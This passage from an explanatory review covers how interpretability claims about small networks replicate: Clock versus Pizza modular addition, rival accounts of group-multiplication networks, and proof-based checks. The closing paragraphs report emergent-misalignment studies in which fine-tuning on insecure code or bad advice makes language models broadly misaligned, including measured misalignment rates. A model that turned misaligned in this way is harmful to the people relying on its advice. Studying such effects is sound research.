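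In the fixed-attention network, the score of the correct answer depended strongly on *a* − *b*, as the Pizza formula predicts, but in the ordinary network it did not. On each circle, the Pizza formula explained 99 percent of the variation in the fixed-attention network's scores. The Clock formula explained 75 percent, so a researcher who tried only that formula might have concluded that the network was an imperfect Clock.

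These results are compatible with the rotation account of the original network, but they show that the account depends on a condition that studying one network couldn't reveal. The Clock algorithm has to multiply its inputs, which ordinary attention can do, while the Pizza algorithm needs only something like an absolute value, which neurons compute easily. When Zhong and colleagues varied attention strength and network width, the network switched sharply between the two algorithms. Some networks used several algorithms at once.

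### Rival accounts of the same networks

Modular addition is one example of what mathematicians call a group, and rearranging five objects is another. There are 120 possible rearrangements, and performing one after another always gives a rearrangement from the same set. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that networks learn all such tasks in the same general way. On their account, the network represents each element *a* by a matrix ρ(*a*), multiplies two matrices to get ρ(*ab*), and scores each candidate *c* by

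trace(ρ(*ab*) ρ(*c*)⁻¹),

where the trace is the sum of the numbers on a matrix's diagonal. The score is highest when *c* = *ab*. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations and the score is 2cos(*w*(*a*+*b*−*c*)), so the rotation account is a special case.

Chughtai and colleagues' evidence resembled Nanda and colleagues' evidence for rotation. In a network that learned to combine rearrangements of five objects, two of these trace functions explained 85 percent of the variation in the logits. Removing the main predicted component from the neurons raised the loss from almost zero to 7.55, which is worse than guessing. They found similar patterns in seven groups and two architectures. However, networks trained with different seeds learned different matrices, and different numbers of them.

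*Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (Stander, Yu and colleagues, 2023) used an identical set-up and reached a different conclusion. According to the paper, each neuron responds to cosets, such as the set of all rearrangements that put a particular object in a particular position. The neuron adds two numbers, one for each input, and their sum is zero exactly when the combined rearrangement belongs to the set. An active neuron therefore shows that the rearrangement is not in the set. Five objects and five positions give 25 such sets, which together are enough to identify any rearrangement.

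Most of the earlier evidence fits both accounts. Stander and colleagues prove that if a network counts how many of these sets contain both *ab* and *c*, its scores will correlate with the traces even if it never multiplies any matrices. They also looked for the matrices and their multiplication, and found them only in the simplest case, which records whether a rearrangement is even or odd. Training more networks couldn't have settled the dispute, because both accounts predict these correlations in every network.

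They tested their coset account with interventions, such as making neurons output the absolute value of their input instead of replacing negative inputs with zero. Accuracy stayed perfect and the loss fell, as the account predicts. But when Wu, Jaburi and colleagues repeated the interventions on a network that the coset account can't describe, they got similar results (*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, 2024). The interventions could have produced evidence against the account, but the results support it only weakly.

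Wu, Jaburi and colleagues test an explanation more strictly, by using it to prove that a network is accurate. They build an idealized network that follows the explanation exactly and calculate how far the correct answer's logit exceeds every other. They then calculate the most that the real network's logits can differ from the idealized ones in favour of a wrong answer. If the correct answer leads by 5 in the idealized network and the real network can reduce that lead by at most 3, the real network must also be right. The proof has to be quicker than checking every input, so it works only if the explanation captures most of what the network does.

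They applied this test to 100 networks that learned the five-object task from different random starting weights. The coset account guaranteed no accuracy for any of them. That doesn't prove the account false, because the calculation uses the worst case for anything an explanation leaves unspecified. A more detailed account, which combines the matrices with the cosets, guaranteed at least 95 percent accuracy for 45 of the networks but no accuracy for about half. In many of the failures, they found specific departures from their account, such as missing neurons.

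Every network they examined had both of the properties that the earlier papers had identified. A replication that checked only those properties would have succeeded every time, even though the fuller algorithm describes only about half of the networks. A more detailed claim about a mechanism is harder to replicate, but a successful replication of it shows more.

### A more abstract description

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that Clock and Pizza networks follow the same strategy at a more abstract level. The strategy resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, which lets us identify a whole number below 91 from its remainders after division by 7 and by 13. For example, only 10 leaves remainders of 3 and 10. In a network, the neurons of each frequency pick out a group of plausible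 answers, and only the correct answer fits well with every frequency. These groups are approximate, so the strategy also works for a prime modulus such as 59.

McCracken and colleagues' theory predicts that the number of frequencies a network needs grows with the logarithm of the modulus, and they found this growth in all three architectures they tested. They could also replace the inputs to neurons with simple waves, often without losing accuracy, though neurons in the later layers of multi-layer transformers required more complicated waves. They conjecture that the same description covers all groups, partly because Stander and colleagues found cosets in networks that learn permutations, but they haven't tested the groups in between.

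The abstract description and the distinction between Clock and Pizza can both be correct. The description applies to more networks because it leaves out how a network combines its two inputs, but without that detail it can't be used to predict that a Pizza network will have trouble with opposite numbers.

### How to read a failed replication

Before researchers draw conclusions from not finding an effect, they should check that their experiment would have detected it. In one of Ootani's experiments, 27 percent of runs with identical settings grokked. Someone who tried three seeds would see no grokking 39 percent of the time (0.73³) and might decide that the phenomenon wasn't real. Ten seeds would reduce that chance to about 4 percent.

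If a good enough test doesn't reproduce the result in a new model, the claim might be false, the new model might use a different mechanism, or the result might depend on an unstated condition. Rerunning the original experiment with better controls is usually the best way to start.

| Explanation | The original experiment with better controls | The new model |
|---|---|---|
| The claim was false | The result disappears | The proposed part has no special effect |
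| A different mechanism | The result holds | Changing some other part removes the behaviour |
| An unstated condition | The result holds | The result appears once one setting matches the original |

Rao and colleagues' rapid recovery belongs in the first row because it mostly vanished in their own model. The Pizza algorithm fits both of the other rows, because it is a different mechanism and attention strength helps determine when it appears. Li and colleagues failed to transfer a misalignment direction from insecure code to medical advice, and that result is still unclassified.

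EMERGE reports that fine-tuning barely changed Qwen3.8-27B's overall misalignment rate, which went from 13.5 to 13.7 percent. The model might resist emergent misalignment, but Domingues and colleagues suggest that the fine-tuning may have had less effect because 48 of the model's 64 layers use a mechanism other than attention to carry information between positions, and the adapters didn't change it. Fine-tuning all the weights would test this. If broad misalignment then appeared, researchers would need to say which weights training must be able to change for the original finding to hold. If the model learned to give bad advice in the training domain but still behaved well elsewhere, the null result would be evidence of a real difference between models, and researchers could look for its cause by comparing Qwen3.8-27B with the more susceptible Qwen3-32B.
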